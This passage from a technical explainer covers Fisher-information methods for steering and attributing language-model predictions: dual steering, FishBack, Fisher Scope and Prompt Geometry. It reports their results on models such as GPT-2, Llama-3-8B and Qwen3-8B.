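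*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a gradient-like vector to an activation as a type mismatch. Its example is a linear probe, a vector whose dot product with an activation indicates whether some concept is present. The probe scores activations, whereas steering requires a change in an activation. Converting the probe into such a change requires a metric, and adding the probe directly amounts to choosing ordinary Euclidean length as the metric.

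The Fisher matrix F measures the size of a small step by how much it changes the model's predictions. Among all small steps that cause the same KL divergence, the step along F⁻¹g raises the target's log-probability most. In the toy network, this direction is (2, −1) for target A. It raises A's logit by 2 and lowers the logits of B and C by 1 each, so the ratio of B's probability to C's does not change. The following table compares two steps that the gradient predicts will each raise log p(A) by 0.1.

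| | Along g | Along F⁻¹g |
|---|---|---|
| Step | (0.190, −0.180) | (0.245, −0.122) |
| Euclidean length | 0.262 | 0.274 |
| Estimated KL divergence | 0.01342 | 0.01335 |
| C's share of the probability outside A (1.80% before) | 2.12% | 1.80% |

The step along F⁻¹g is longer than the step along g but disturbs the other tokens' probabilities less. Its total KL divergence is only 0.5% lower, because g lies within about one degree of the most sensitive direction. The reduction can be much larger when a gradient has substantial components in both sensitive and insensitive directions.

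F⁻¹g selects the same step when the network is rewritten in other coordinates. Picozzi confirmed this numerically on language models, and cites Chentsov's theorem, which shows that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to an overall scale, that stays the same under transformations preserving statistical information. This is a good reason to prefer the Fisher metric for measuring changes in a distribution. However, it weights tokens only by their probability, so it may be a poor choice if some changes matter more to the user than others.

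Park and colleagues developed a method called dual steering from this idea. It adds the probe to the average unembedding row, rather than to the last hidden state as in ordinary steering, and then finds the hidden state that produces this new average. For small steps, this is the same as moving the hidden state along F⁻¹ times the probe. In one test, they tried to change the next verb in Gemma-3-4B's continuation of "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" to its third-person form. Dual steering moved probability directly from words such as "maintain" to words such as "maintains", while ordinary steering moved considerable probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way.

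### FishBack: steering at earlier layers

Researchers usually steer a model at its middle layers, where the appropriate metric is G rather than F. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, developed a steering method based on G. They use a probe β at the last hidden state to measure a concept, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. The gradient of this measurement with respect to the earlier activation is q = Jᵀβ. They then look for the step that raises the concept's score by a chosen amount ρ with the smallest estimated KL divergence:

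Δ = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q).

G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, used in place of the inverse when some directions have no effect on the output. In practice, many of G's eigenvalues are close to zero, so Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G before inverting it. They take up to 30 steps, updating the gradient and the metric as they go.

On GPT-2 Small, they computed G exactly and compared it with the closest multiple of the identity matrix, for which every direction would be equally sensitive. Measured by the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the difference was more than 97% as large as G itself at every layer tested. A matrix with only 6 to 34 equally sensitive directions out of 768, and no sensitivity in the rest, would differ by the same proportion. Most directions therefore have little immediate effect on the prediction.

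The steering tests covered three changes of verb form: third person ("run" to "runs"), progressive ("run" to "running") and past tense ("run" to "ran"). Wang and colleagues used each method to raise the new form's share of the two forms' combined probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They then measured the unwanted change as the KL divergence over all other tokens, after rescaling those tokens' probabilities to sum to 1. The table gives the median ratio of each method's unwanted change to FishBack's, so values above 1 mean that FishBack caused less unwanted change. The results for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

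| Comparison | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference between average activations) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts' activations) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| FishBack with a Euclidean metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The comparison with a Euclidean metric is the best evidence that the Fisher matrix itself helps, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same. On GPT-2 Small, FishBack caused less unwanted change than CAA in only 69% of cases.

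On GPT-2 Small, using F at an earlier layer without the Jacobian caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much unwanted change as using G, depending on the layer. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar, while those for Llama-3-8B were inconclusive. So the measure has to account for the layers in between, as the formula JᵀFJ implies.

The advantage over the other methods nearly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models' layers. At that depth, only one of 18 comparisons remained statistically significant in Llama-3-8B, and two of 18 in Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity varying less between directions at these layers, so that correcting the metric helps less.

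The tests are limited because they compare the two methods only in cases where both reached the target. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68–75% of the targets and the Euclidean version only 23–36%, so the ratios describe a selected group of cases.

The steps also differed from the formula. The exact solution's component along q was often too small to make reasonable progress, so Wang and colleagues fixed that component and took only the remaining direction from the solution. Their proof that the formula gives the least disturbance therefore does not directly cover the steps they tested.

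Finally, the measure of unwanted change leaves out changes among the verbs, such as a shift from "maintains" to "operates". Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that the verb pairs hold little probability in the test texts. But they selected texts in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to the pairs and together held at least 70% of the probability. The results are still good evidence of less disturbance to tokens outside the pairs, but those tokens initially held at most 30% of the probability.

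### Fisher Scope: tracing the whole distribution to words

Fisher Scope, the third of Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes, measures each input token's influence along u₁, the most sensitive direction at the last hidden state. With J_t again the Jacobian of that state with respect to token t's embedding, the score is

‖u₁ᵀJ_t‖.

The model's probabilities and unembedding rows determine u₁, so finding it takes no extra pass through the network.

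A fuller measure would be the trace of J_tᵀFJ_t, which is proportional to the expected KL divergence for small random changes to an embedding. Fisher Scope keeps only the part due to u₁. In the toy network, u₁ accounts for 95% of the trace of F, but in LLaMA-3.2 1B it accounted for only about 37% on average. Using up to 256 directions improved the rankings only slightly and took up to 256 times as many backward passes.

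Fisher Scope is useful when several next words would be reasonable. In a translation of Dante's *Inferno*, LLaMA-3.2 3B gave a high probability to "world" as the translation of "mondo", and Fisher Scope traced the prediction to that one Italian word. For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the model spread its probability over several wordings, and Fisher Scope traced the distribution to several words of the source phrase.

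When Liu and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing influential tokens with zeros, Fisher Scope scored better on average than both Semantic Scope and Input × Gradient in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, even though it does not use the correct answer. Most of the improvements were small. On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, for example, Fisher Scope's score of −1.32 was 0.02 better than Semantic Scope's. Integrated gradients did better than Fisher Scope in one case, Gemma-3 4B on translation.

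Measuring the whole vocabulary can also be a disadvantage. When LLaMA continued a series of numbers, Fisher Scope gave low scores to early numbers that Temperature Scope rated influential. Liu and colleagues suggest that these numbers mainly affect which number comes next, while Fisher Scope also counts changes among words and punctuation.

### Saturation affects the Fisher matrix too

Saturation remains a problem even without a target token. At h = (6, 3), where the toy network assigns A a high probability, the trace of F falls from 0.414 to 0.090. The larger eigenvalue is 0.090, and the smaller is close to zero because C has almost no probability.

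The square root of the trace, which is in the same units as a gradient norm, falls proportionally less than the norm of A's gradient. It falls from 0.643 to 0.301, while the norm falls from 0.382 to 0.067. This is because the Fisher matrix includes B, whose gradient remains large even though its probability is only 4.7%. The trace still approaches zero as the model approaches certainty. When B's probability is 4.7%, setting the first entry of h to zero causes a KL divergence of 2.72, but the estimate from F is only 0.81.

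Activation plateaus have a similar effect at earlier layers, because the small Jacobians there make G small too.

The approximation also becomes less reliable when the model is nearly certain of the next token. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) assumes that every token has a probability above zero for the second-order expansion, and requires a minimum probability for results near certainty. A softmax never assigns a token exactly zero probability, so the expansion is always valid for small enough steps, but those steps may be too small to be useful.

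We can reduce the error by measuring the length of the whole path between two activations. The Fisher length of a short step is √(ΔᵀFΔ), and adding up the lengths of many short steps gives the length of the path. For the change from (6, 3) to (0, 3), the measures are:

| How the length is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Using F at (6, 3) only | 1.28 |
| Averaging the lengths found at the two ends | 1.29 |
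| Adding up short steps along the path | 2.27 |
| √(2 × actual KL divergence, averaged over both directions) | 2.33 |

Adding the other end barely helps here, because the model is confident in A at one end and in B at the other. It is most sensitive in the middle, where the two tokens are about equally likely.

### Prompt Geometry: a test on reworded messages

A larger experiment found the same ranking of methods. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) used the Fisher matrix to measure the distance between prompts. An earlier paper, *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024), applied Fisher information to the embeddings of a question to measure how strongly context could influence a model's answer. Both studies use input embeddings rather than later activations, so J covers the whole network.

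Cavanagh and colleagues wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token with another that had a similar embedding. Including the originals, this gave 10,200 prompts per model. For every pair of prompts from the same message, they compared the calculated distance with the actual KL divergence between the next-token distributions, averaged over both directions. The table gives the rank correlation within each message's set of prompts, averaged over messages.

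| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher distance, measured at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher distance, averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher distance along the path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The path measure used five segments. With ten segments on a smaller set of 40 messages, the correlation for Qwen3-0.6B rose from 0.83 to 0.87. The high correlations are strong evidence that local sensitivities, summed along the path, account for most of the differences in how much these replacements changed the output.

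The purely local measure is closer to the activation gradient, and it did much worse. It would be most useful for predicting the effects of rewording a message from the original alone. When Cavanagh and colleagues tested only pairs of an original and one replacement, its correlation on Qwen3-0.6B was 0.22, about the same as the 0.21 for Euclidean distance. On GPT-2 Small it was 0.35, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. Measuring at the reworded prompt instead raised the correlation on Qwen3-0.6B to 0.61, but this requires running the reworded prompt.

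One reason for the failure is that swapping a word is too large a step for a local approximation, which is also a problem for the input gradient. The Fisher length of the same step was typically about 1.6 times as large near the middle of the path between the two words' embeddings as at its ends in Qwen3-0.6B, and about four times as large in GPT-2 Small. Points between the two embeddings don't correspond to real tokens, so part of this increase may reflect how the models respond to unfamiliar embeddings.

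The local measure also underestimated the effect of replacing function words, such as prepositions and pronouns. In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3-0.6B answer in French. This was the largest change among the 50 replacements, and "vous" caused the second largest. The path measure ranked "Vous" second and "vous" first, but the local measure ranked them 26th and 42nd.

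Testing a rewording with the path measure of Fisher distance takes six passes that carry derivatives through the model, whereas one ordinary forward pass on the reworded prompt is enough to compute the exact KL divergence. Only the local measure could save computation, because G could be calculated once for a message and reused for every possible replacement. Cavanagh and colleagues proposed this but did not test it.

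Computing G for hidden activations also takes a lot of computation. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, G has nearly 17 million entries, and calculating J would take thousands of passes. Wang and colleagues instead estimated only the 50 most sensitive directions, which took about 280 partial forward passes per text. If we need only the trace, we can sample tokens from the model's distribution and average their squared gradient norms, which takes one backward pass per sampled token. This average is correct in expectation, but it may need many samples when unlikely tokens with large gradients contribute much of the total.
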